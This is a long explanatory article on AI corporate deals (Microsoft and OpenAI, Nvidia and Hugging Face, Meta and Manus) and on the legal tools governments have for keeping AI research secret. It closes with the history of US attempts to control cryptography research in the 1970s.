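Microsoft had acquired these rights by investing in OpenAI. Quartz (2026) lists investments of $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

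This gave the two companies opposite interests in how AGI was defined. The more successful OpenAI became, the more it could gain by declaring AGI and ending Microsoft's access. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, notes a report that a later agreement tied AGI to a system's ability to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Accountants could check a profit figure, but a system's profits may have little to do with its intelligence.

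The companies revised the terms when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission, and Microsoft held a stake of about 27% afterwards. The table draws on the companies' announcements (OpenAI 2025, 2026) and, for Microsoft's earlier promise not to pursue AGI, on The Decoder.

| Subject | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
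|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive licence, excluding AGI | Licence through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Access until OpenAI declared AGI | Access until AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on it |
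| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred until 2030 | Allowed, with a limit on training compute if it uses OpenAI's technology before AGI | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Under the October terms, Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest, but the contract did not count architecture, weights or the code for running and fine-tuning models as research. Microsoft could therefore keep using a model after losing the right to learn how OpenAI would train the next one. Willison concludes that the April amendment ended the AGI clause. This is clearly true of the payments, but the announcement doesn't say whether a finding of AGI would still end Microsoft's access to research methods.

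The contract also affected what OpenAI could release to the public. According to the October announcement, OpenAI was "now able to release open weight models" that met certain capability criteria. This implies an earlier restriction, but not an absolute one, since OpenAI had released open weights two months before. Microsoft's rights also limited which cloud companies could sell access to the models. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to distribute its platform for AI agents through Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in the company. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. The April amendment then let OpenAI use any cloud.

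Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. He said Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI gave it broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). That describes the legal rights accurately but understates Microsoft's influence. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Microsoft already had a licence to the models and owned the computers they ran on. Nadella told a journalist at the time, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." The American Bazaar reports that he defended the remark in court as an attempt to reassure customers.

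The board reinstated Altman within days. GeekWire reports that Nadella then objected to two candidates for the new board because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that a person he had suggested later joined it. Nadella testified that Altman and others had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored those views. But Microsoft supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing, so ignoring it would have been risky.

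### Do large companies buy start-ups to shut them down?

A buyer may also acquire a company to stop its research. The economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for such cases among drug companies in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021). Their theory starts from the fact that a new product is worth less to a company whose existing product it would replace.

Suppose an established company earns $100 million from a drug. A start-up has a similar drug that would cost $20 million to finish. It would then earn $40 million and reduce the established company's earnings to $50 million. The start-up would finish the drug, for a gain of $20 million. If the established company owned and sold both drugs, it would earn $115 million, only $15 million more than it earns already, so finishing the second drug would not be worth the cost. But keeping that drug off the market is worth $50 million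 to the established company, so it can offer the start-up more than the project is worth and then cancel the project.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects. They counted two drugs as overlapping if they treated the same kind of disease through the same biological mechanism. Buyers that already had an overlapping drug were about 23% less likely to continue developing the acquired project than buyers without one. The effect was concentrated among buyers with the most to protect, those with few competitors or with years left on their patents. The researchers estimated that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, meaning purchases made to shut down a potential competitor's project. These deals also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify antitrust authorities.

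Cunningham, Ederer and Ma found little sign of two other possible reasons for cancelling projects: that buyers only wanted the scientists, or that they planned to use the technology elsewhere. In AI, buyers plainly do want the scientists. Google paid for Shazeer so that he would work on Gemini, and Nvidia has put Groq's technology to use.

Shutting down a project is also more effective in the drug industry than in AI, because a patent on a molecule stops everyone else from developing it. An AI company that shelves a training method cannot easily stop a rival from discovering it, or former employees from recreating something similar. Economists would struggle to repeat the study in AI, because abandoned training runs don't leave public records as drug trials do.

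AI acquisitions seem more likely to redirect research than to end it. The public still loses an independent developer, and perhaps also the papers its researchers would have published. The incentive to protect an existing product may still matter in AI. Google had reason to worry that a chatbot would take users from its search engine, so it might have wanted to buy one and neglect it.

A company may also neglect its own research after investing in someone else's. The economists Cristina Caffarra, Gregory Crawford and Tommaso Valletti call this a "reverse" killer acquisition. Nadella's testimony partly fits this description. He said Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams and was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development". But Microsoft kept some research of its own and later expanded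 it under Suleyman.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

A buyer can gain influence over other people's research without owning it. Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, whose website is the main place where developers share AI models. Nvidia said at the time that the site had more than 18 million users and held at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* reports that about $11.9 billion of the $12.93 billion price is for investors and up to about $1 billion is for shares to retain employees who join Nvidia.

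Nvidia would not acquire the models that other people have uploaded. The models' licences would still apply, and anyone who has downloaded a model could keep using it. But Nvidia would control the established route by which new models reach developers, which Teece would call a complementary asset. It could make models easier to use on its own chips than on a competitor's, or raise the price of hosting. It might also see which models were becoming popular before its competitors did.

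Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the platform will remain open to models, software, clouds and chips from across the industry, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. His promise is more specific than the one DeepMind's founders obtained on AGI, and outsiders can check whether Nvidia keeps it. But the promise alone gives a competing chipmaker no obvious right to sue if Nvidia breaks it. A regulator could fix this by making the promise a binding condition of the purchase.

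The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The report, by Reuters, relies on two unnamed sources. Such inquiries often end without a lawsuit. The department has also examined Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia also promised to keep that software open. It expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027.

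### When a government vetoes the sale

Competition authorities consider whether a sale would harm customers, but governments can also block one on grounds of national security. The United States has reviewed foreign purchases on these grounds since the 1970s. Britain has required advance approval for purchases in several sensitive fields, including parts of AI, since 2022, so a sale like DeepMind's would probably need approval today. The British law covers technology as well as companies. The government first used it to block a deal when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing computer-vision technology to a Chinese firm.

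China used its own powers against Meta's purchase of Manus, a company whose AI agent can browse the internet and write reports. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it laid off staff in China and presented itself as a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

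Chinese officials soon began to investigate whether the deal broke laws on export controls and technology transfer. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the companies to cancel it (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*). Meta had said that the purchase complied fully with the law, but by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). China probably had leverage because Manus's founders were Chinese and Chinese companies spend billions of dollars a year on advertising with Meta.

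On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since Meta bought the company on 29 December, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, which attributed this to regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world".

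The companies could return the shares and delete the data, but Meta's engineers had been able to learn from Manus for months before the order. The veto may have a larger effect on future sales. According to Small, the veto alarmed founders and investors who had hoped that moving a Chinese start-up to Singapore would keep Beijing and Washington out of its affairs.

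## Can a government make AI research secret?

A government can block a company's sale to a foreign buyer, but the company's researchers can still publish what they know. To stop them, the government needs power over the information itself. American law gives it no general power to make AI research secret, so officials would have to rely on four older powers, which Congress and past presidents created mainly with weapons in mind.

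| Power | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official finds that disclosure could damage national security | Officials, contractors and others who receive the information on condition of secrecy | Research that a company or university does independently |
| Atomic Energy Act | The information concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear fuel | Everyone | AI methods in general |
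| Invention Secrecy Act | A defence agency objects to the disclosure of an invention in a patent application | The applicant and anyone else who knows of the order | Inventions that nobody tries to patent |
| Export controls | Someone sends listed technology abroad or reveals it to a foreign national | Anyone who has the technology | Published research |

### Classification

*Classification* is a government's formal marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosure. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets an official classify information only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Officials may not classify basic research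 that is not clearly related to national security.

If a laboratory develops a training method with its own money, officials cannot classify it just because a foreign army would find it useful. The Defense Department can classify a version it pays the laboratory to adapt for drones, and an intelligence agency can classify the results of its own tests on the finished model. In either case, the laboratory can still publish the original method unless it has signed a contract not to.

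People usually have to sign a secrecy agreement before they see classified information, and it can bind them long after they leave. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had not submitted it for review as he had agreed, although the government did not argue that the book contained secrets. An AI researcher who wants to see how her model performed in a classified test may have to accept similar limits on what she writes later.

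### Secret from creation

Congress went much further with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954, information about designing, making or using these weapons is secret unless the government has released it. The same is true of information about producing nuclear fuel and using it to generate energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to mark it first, and it does not matter who worked it out. A physicist who designs a warhead in her own notebook may not pass the design on.

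The Atomic Energy Act might cover a chatbot's answer if it contained a workable warhead design, but the Act does not cover the method used to train the chatbot. Congress would have to pass a new law to make such methods "born secret", meaning secret from the moment they are created. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) ranked ten ways the US government could influence AI for national security reasons, and judged a born-secret law the least likely. They saw no obvious motive for one and noted that many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional.

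A motive for secrecy is easier to imagine now that AI models can break into computer systems. Congress would still struggle to define which research to make secret, because a better training method might improve a translation program as much as a cyberweapon, whereas a warhead design has hardly any civilian use.

### How a patent application becomes secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors. It authorises a *secrecy order*, which withholds a patent and forbids the applicant to disclose the invention. A researcher with no government funding could receive such an order after applying for a patent on a way to train AI agents to find weaknesses in software.

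Patent office staff first screen her application for anything that might affect national security. According to a court filing by two federal employees' unions, described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this work and spend little more than two minutes on each application. They use a list of sensitive subjects that she cannot see. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that the last readable edition dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. The government has blacked out nearly all of the later editions it released.

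If the examiners find something sensitive, they refer the application to a defence agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the agency can have an invention kept secret if the government has a property interest in it and disclosure "might" harm national security. For a private invention, the agency has to conclude that disclosure *would* be harmful. The patent commissioner must then issue a secrecy order.

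The US patent office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest lets the researcher use and share the technology as long as she does not export it unlawfully. A stricter type requires her to treat it as classified, and a general order covers cases that fit neither. Examiners continue to assess her application but stop just before granting a patent.

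An order lasts one year, and the agency can have it renewed every year indefinitely. In wartime or a declared national emergency, the order can continue without annual renewal. The researcher may ask the patent office to lift the order, but the office sends her request to the defence agency for a decision. If it refuses, she can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The patent office expects only about five requests a year to lift an order, though thousands of orders are in force.

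The inventor can also claim compensation from the agency. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and she can sue for the rest. Such claims often fail, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, because she has to prove how much she lost, but the order stopped her from finding the customers and investors whose offers would be her evidence. In 1980, the court in *Constant v. United States* accepted that lost financing and licences could support a claim, but the inventor received nothing after the trial because his estimate of the damage was too speculative. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to court papers collected by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that monitors government secrecy.

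If she knowingly discloses the invention anyway, she risks a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of her patent rights.

### How many secrecy orders are there?

Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's counts. American fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year-end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
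|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

Patent attorney Hansen (2026) reports in the video *Your patent sucks* that 6,543 secrecy orders were in force in fiscal 2025, and that 18 new ones were imposed on private inventors that year. These figures are second-hand, but the total is in line with earlier years.

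Private inventors received only 76 of the 674 new orders between 2020 and 2024, or about 11%. The rest covered work that the government had done or sponsored. Such work accounted for all of the large increase in 2024. The Navy requested 168 of that year's orders and the Air Force requested 113. Of all the orders that year, 145 were of the mildest type. Private inventors once received a larger share. They received 49 orders in 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), and 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018.

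The counts are broken down by the agency that asked for the order but not by technology, so nobody outside the government can tell how many orders concern AI. Fischer and colleagues made an informed guess in 2021 that agencies were probably monitoring AI patent applications and might already have had some made secret. No secrecy order on a training method appears to have become public. The table suggests that any such order would most likely involve a military project.

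### Why most training methods escape

An agency can act under the Invention Secrecy Act only when someone applies for a patent, so the Act does not cover training methods that a laboratory keeps as trade secrets. A laboratory can patent some of its methods and still keep the ones it values most secret.

The Act also does little about researchers who publish quickly. American law lets an inventor publish first and apply for a patent up to a year later. Nestor argues that the secrecy system became weaker in 2013, when a change in patent law widened the exceptions for earlier disclosure, especially abroad. An order that arrives after publication can still delay the patent, but it cannot make the research secret again. Google first applied for a patent on the transformer less than three weeks before the paper appeared. The government would have had to recognise the idea's importance and order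 secrecy in that time, and hardly anyone recognised it that early.

Nestor proposes narrowing the exceptions for sensitive inventions and giving inventors better notice of what the government considers sensitive. Narrower exceptions would matter little to AI researchers who want credit for a paper more than a patent.

### Export controls and foreign colleagues

Export controls apply to information whether or not anyone tries to patent it. The Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and exporters need a licence to send them to certain countries. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use something on the list, and an engineer can export it in an email or a conversation.

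American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a *deemed export*. If a researcher explains a listed technology to a Chinese colleague who is in California on a work visa, her employer may need the same licence as if she had sent the explanation to Beijing. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are permanent residents or have asylum.

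Information that is already public is exempt, and so is fundamental research. The regulations define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A university group that plans to publish its training method can therefore discuss it freely with foreign students. A company that keeps the same method secret for commercial reasons cannot rely on this exemption, so its secrecy can make the research subject to government control.

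The exemption matters only for technology on the list, and most AI training methods are not on it. A narrow rule from January 2020 covered software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. The controls that most affect AI companies apply to chips.

The exemption grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when American officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open university research. President Reagan settled the government's position in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which says that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Under the directive, if the government needs to control federally funded research at a university, it should classify the research. It should not restrict unclassified work in other ways unless a statute requires this.

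NSDD-189 makes officials decide openly, and preferably before the work begins, whether a project is secret. Otherwise a scientist might finish a project and then find that she couldn't discuss it. But it is a presidential directive, so a later president can replace it without Congress. It also distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, so it offers little protection to the work that frontier laboratories keep to themselves.

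Fischer and colleagues considered a milder alternative, in which AI researchers would voluntarily send drafts to a government body before publication. They expected few to take part unless the dangers became much more immediate, because researchers compete to publish quickly. The volume of papers would also overwhelm the reviewers.

### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration placed model weights under export control for the first time. The rule would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to much of the world. It exempted open weights, however large the model, because export law does not control published information. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

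The rule restricted model weights but did not stop anyone from publishing a training method. Because it exempted open weights, a company could avoid the licence requirement by releasing its model's weights publicly. Officials expected that the developers of the strongest models would not want to do this.

Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The administration said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with friendly countries. Export controls on chips remained.

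### What the Constitution protects

Even a clearly written secrecy law would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before it is published. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. A laboratory publishing its own research would start with a stronger case than the newspapers had, because the Pentagon Papers were the government's own documents.

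In 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. No higher court ruled on whether the Atomic Energy Act can make a private citizen's ideas secret. An AI paper would be harder to ban than a bomb design. Officials would have to show that publishing it would directly cause serious harm, but readers would need a great deal of computing power to use it.

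Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors may also be unconstitutional prior restraints. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) found no sign that anyone had challenged one in court on that ground. An inventor who tried would face several obstacles. The Act lets her claim money but gives her no clear way to have a judge lift the order, and the government can refuse to produce evidence that it regards as a state secret. A government lawyer could also argue that she could have avoided the procedure by not applying for a patent. But besides denying her a patent, the order forbids her to talk about her own idea.

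The law is less settled for code. In the cryptography disputes of the 1990s, several federal judges treated source code as expression. In a 2001 case about software that unlocked DVDs, an appeals court accepted this view but still upheld a ban on distributing the software because of what it did when run.

No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. A developer that publishes them can argue that researchers learn from them and that releasing them shares scientific results. The government can reply that nobody wrote the numbers and hardly anyone can read them, so they work more like a machine than a book. If a court followed the DVD case, Congress might be able to restrict weights because of what the model can do, but a ban on explaining the training method would still be very hard to defend.

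The First Amendment mainly helps people who want to speak, especially academics and companies that release open weights. It does little for outsiders who want a secretive laboratory to disclose more.

### Did officials plan to classify AI mathematics?

In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast that Biden administration officials had talked to him that spring about making AI research secret. He said he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already taught everywhere. By his account, the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics of AI if it had to.

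If an official did say this, the comparison was poor. The Atomic Energy Act restricted weapons and nuclear fuel, and universities went on teaching nuclear physics. Congress passed the act before most of the world knew how to build a bomb, while the mathematics of AI is already in textbooks around the world. Officials could not use ordinary classification either, because the government neither owns nor controls that mathematics.

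Published policy also makes it unlikely that the administration had a serious plan to classify AI mathematics. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring the risks of open weights but not restricting them for the time being. The export rule of January 2025 did not restrict open weights or published research. These documents cannot show what someone said in a private meeting, and officials may discuss extreme options that they never pursue. Andreessen was also an interested party, because he invests in AI start-ups and was explaining why he had turned against the Democrats.

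### Britain and China

Britain has a similar patent system. Under the Patents Act 1977, the patent office can block an application from being published if publication might harm national security or public safety. The government must review the ban within nine months of the filing date and then at least once a year. British residents need permission to file abroad first if the invention has military uses or could endanger national security. As in the United States, a company can avoid review by keeping its method a trade secret.

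Anyone who makes an invention in China must submit it for a secrecy review before applying for a patent abroad, or lose the right to a Chinese patent. A separate office handles defence patents. China has also used export controls on AI methods more directly than the United States. Since 2020, companies have needed a licence to export some technologies for recommending content, like those behind TikTok, and some for understanding speech and text. These controls can apply even if a company doesn't seek a patent, and Chinese researchers have no equivalent of the First Amendment to rely on in court.

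### What the United States made secret in 2026

Since June 2026 the US government has kept more of its AI testing secret. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

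The order does not classify the laboratories' research. The government can make the tests secret under its ordinary powers because it produces them. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or advance approval for developing or publishing a model. This leaves the government's powers under other laws intact, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

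Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the framework is unclassified but its tests and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to release test results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted its Astra model.

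The public has also lost a source of information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, used to publish assessments of AI models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes agreements CAISI signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing in classified settings. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing while they carried out the president's order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November.

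A Semafor columnist explains some of this secrecy by noting that early access lets the government learn which cyberattacks will soon be possible, and it would not want an enemy to know. This is a good reason to hide test results that describe a working attack, but a weaker reason to hide the rules. The columnist also notes that nobody approves medicines by a secret method, but thinks the science of testing AI is still so immature that there is little to hide.

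*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that secret rules favour the large companies that have read them, because those companies can prepare for a review while smaller and open-source developers cannot. The disadvantage may be small for now, since the framework is voluntary and, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor, would cover only the most advanced American models. The disadvantage would grow if customers or officials came to expect every serious developer to pass the review.

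The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. In September the government gave it 132 pages, which revealed very little of the framework, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In the autumn, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office had later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

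The Congressional Research Service says companies that take part could face closer questions about their models' architecture and training data. It also warns that collecting these details in federal systems could create a new target for hackers.

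## What happened when governments tried to control cryptography?

In the 1970s American officials worried about university research on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. They tried to limit what researchers could publish, and later what companies could export. Britain's codebreakers had made the central discovery several years before university researchers did, and kept it secret until 1997.

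### How public-key encryption works

People who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, which someone had to deliver safely. Public-key encryption removes this step by giving each person two keys. Bob publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to him, and keeps the other, which he needs to decrypt it. Science writer Simon Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares the public key to a padlock, left by Bob at every post office, that anyone can snap shut but only he can open.

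The mathematical padlock must be easy to close and very hard to force. RSA, the best-known version, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In a toy example, Bob picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send him the number 4, Alice computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Bob raises 31 to the power of 7, his private exponent, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. He chose 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), a calculation that requires both primes. The number 33 is easy to factor, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the product of two well-chosen primes with hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer.

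The US National Security Agency (NSA) had reason to dislike the publication of such methods. It has always had the two jobs of intercepting foreign communications and protecting American ones, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). Strong encryption would make American banks safer, but foreign governments could learn it from the same papers. According to Johnson (1998) in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history that was later declassified, the agency's codebreakers worried especially that public discussion might prompt developing countries to buy better cipher machines.

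### The discovery Britain kept secret

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and wanted to cut the cost of delivering keys. In January 1970 he showed in a classified paper that people could communicate securely without sharing a secret first. His scheme needed impractically large tables, and for three years nobody at GCHQ could find the mathematics to make it practical. Then two young Cambridge graduates, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, each found a method that worked.

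| Discovery | In secret at GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| People need not share a secret beforehand | Ellis, 1970 | Ralph Merkle, 1974 (published 1978); Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
| Encryption based on the product of two primes | Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |
| Two people can agree on a secret key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

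GCHQ did not use the discovery at the time. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says that his employers considered it very seriously but found it too expensive, and he thinks they were right. GCHQ told the NSA, which did not adopt the idea either. Among other doubts, nobody could be sure that factoring large numbers would stay difficult.

In December 1997, weeks after Ellis died, GCHQ put the first of six papers on the internet. Diffie accepted that the British had discovered public key cryptography in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. He had met Ellis in 1982. Ellis kept the secret but told him "you did more with it than we did", The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* reports. GCHQ released Ellis's two original papers only in 2016, to accompany a speech by its director (The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's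 papers on public key cryptography*).

GCHQ got very little from being first. It was about six years ahead on the general idea of public-key cryptography, three to four years ahead on Cocks's method and about two years ahead on Williamson's, but it had no product in service when others caught up. Secrecy may have stopped foreign governments from adopting the method a few years sooner, but computers were expensive and few people outside government wanted encryption. MIT patented RSA, and the algorithm's inventors founded a company that licensed it to software makers.

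The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, concludes that GCHQ never understood the significance of its discovery. That is a little unfair to Ellis, who wanted to solve the problem of delivering keys, still one of the main uses of public-key encryption. But an army can usually send keys by courier. The method is far more useful to strangers, such as a shopper and an online store, whom GCHQ had no reason to serve. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. GCHQ's mathematicians do not seem to have considered them.

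### The letter about arms-export law

Diffie and Hellman, both at Stanford, published their main paper, *New Directions in Cryptography*, in November 1976. The following August, *Scientific American* described RSA, and about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's alumni magazine, the NSA had narrowly missed a chance to interfere. It had reviewed Rivest's application for the government grant that supported the RSA work, but the wording was so general that its reviewers did not see where the work might lead.

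In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. Meyer, a member, warned that the IEEE and its authors could face prosecution if they published or presented work on encryption without the government's permission, because American arms-export rules covered cipher equipment and technical information about it. The rules exempted information that was already public, but it was unclear whether this exemption covered publishing something for the first time.

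Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig planned to present papers at an upcoming IEEE symposium. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice, and argued that weak commercial encryption could itself endanger national security as businesses came to depend on computers. Schwartz thought that publishing was legal. He told Hellman that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to prison for him. He also advised against letting the students speak, because the university might find it hard to justify paying their legal bills. On 10 October Hellman gave both talks while Merkle and Pohlig stood beside him on stage. The government took no action.

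Journalists at *Science* had discovered by then that Meyer worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become its director at almost exactly the time Meyer wrote, denied that the agency was trying to suppress research. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Johnson agrees, but adds that Meyer had been promoting the same use of export law inside the agency, where officials were considering it among other options. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that it would be unconstitutional to require scientists to get a licence before publishing their own ideas about cryptography.

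### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The patent system gave officials a clearer power, the secrecy order. In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through an affiliated foundation for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later, Davida received a secrecy order that allowed him to explain the device's principles only to federal agents. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that had also funded Rivest, had paid for part of the work.

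Carl Nicolai and his partners received an order the same month. Their "phasorphone" scrambled speech on citizens' band radios and telephones with wave patterns that only a receiver with the same code could follow. It would cost about $100, much less than similar devices. Time reported that the inventors had refused the NSA's offers of research contracts and, later, consulting work. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the order did not explain who wanted the invention kept secret or why.

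NSA staff had disagreed about the order. A reader's comment below Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes the agency's declassified account. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, argued that Nicolai had made clever use of well-known techniques and that it was too late to hide them. The staff responsible for interception wanted an order anyway, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

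Davida and Nicolai complained publicly, and newspapers took up both cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. A US House committee later found that officials were still running the secrecy system as they had in the Second World War, without peacetime scrutiny. Unlike most recipients of secrecy orders, Davida had a university's support and Nicolai had a product to sell, so both had reason to protest.

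### Voluntary review

Inman next sought a new law, and the NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive information about cryptography for up to five years. People who disobeyed could be imprisoned for up to five years. The bill made no progress. Congress and the Carter administration wanted to free American business from military restrictions, and the president had just given the Commerce Department responsibility for some civilian encryption.

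Inman had also begun to talk to the researchers. At Berkeley he argued with hostile professors for an hour, until the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked them to suppose that Inman was telling the truth and to say how they would deal with the danger. Johnson writes that the mood changed at once. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel.

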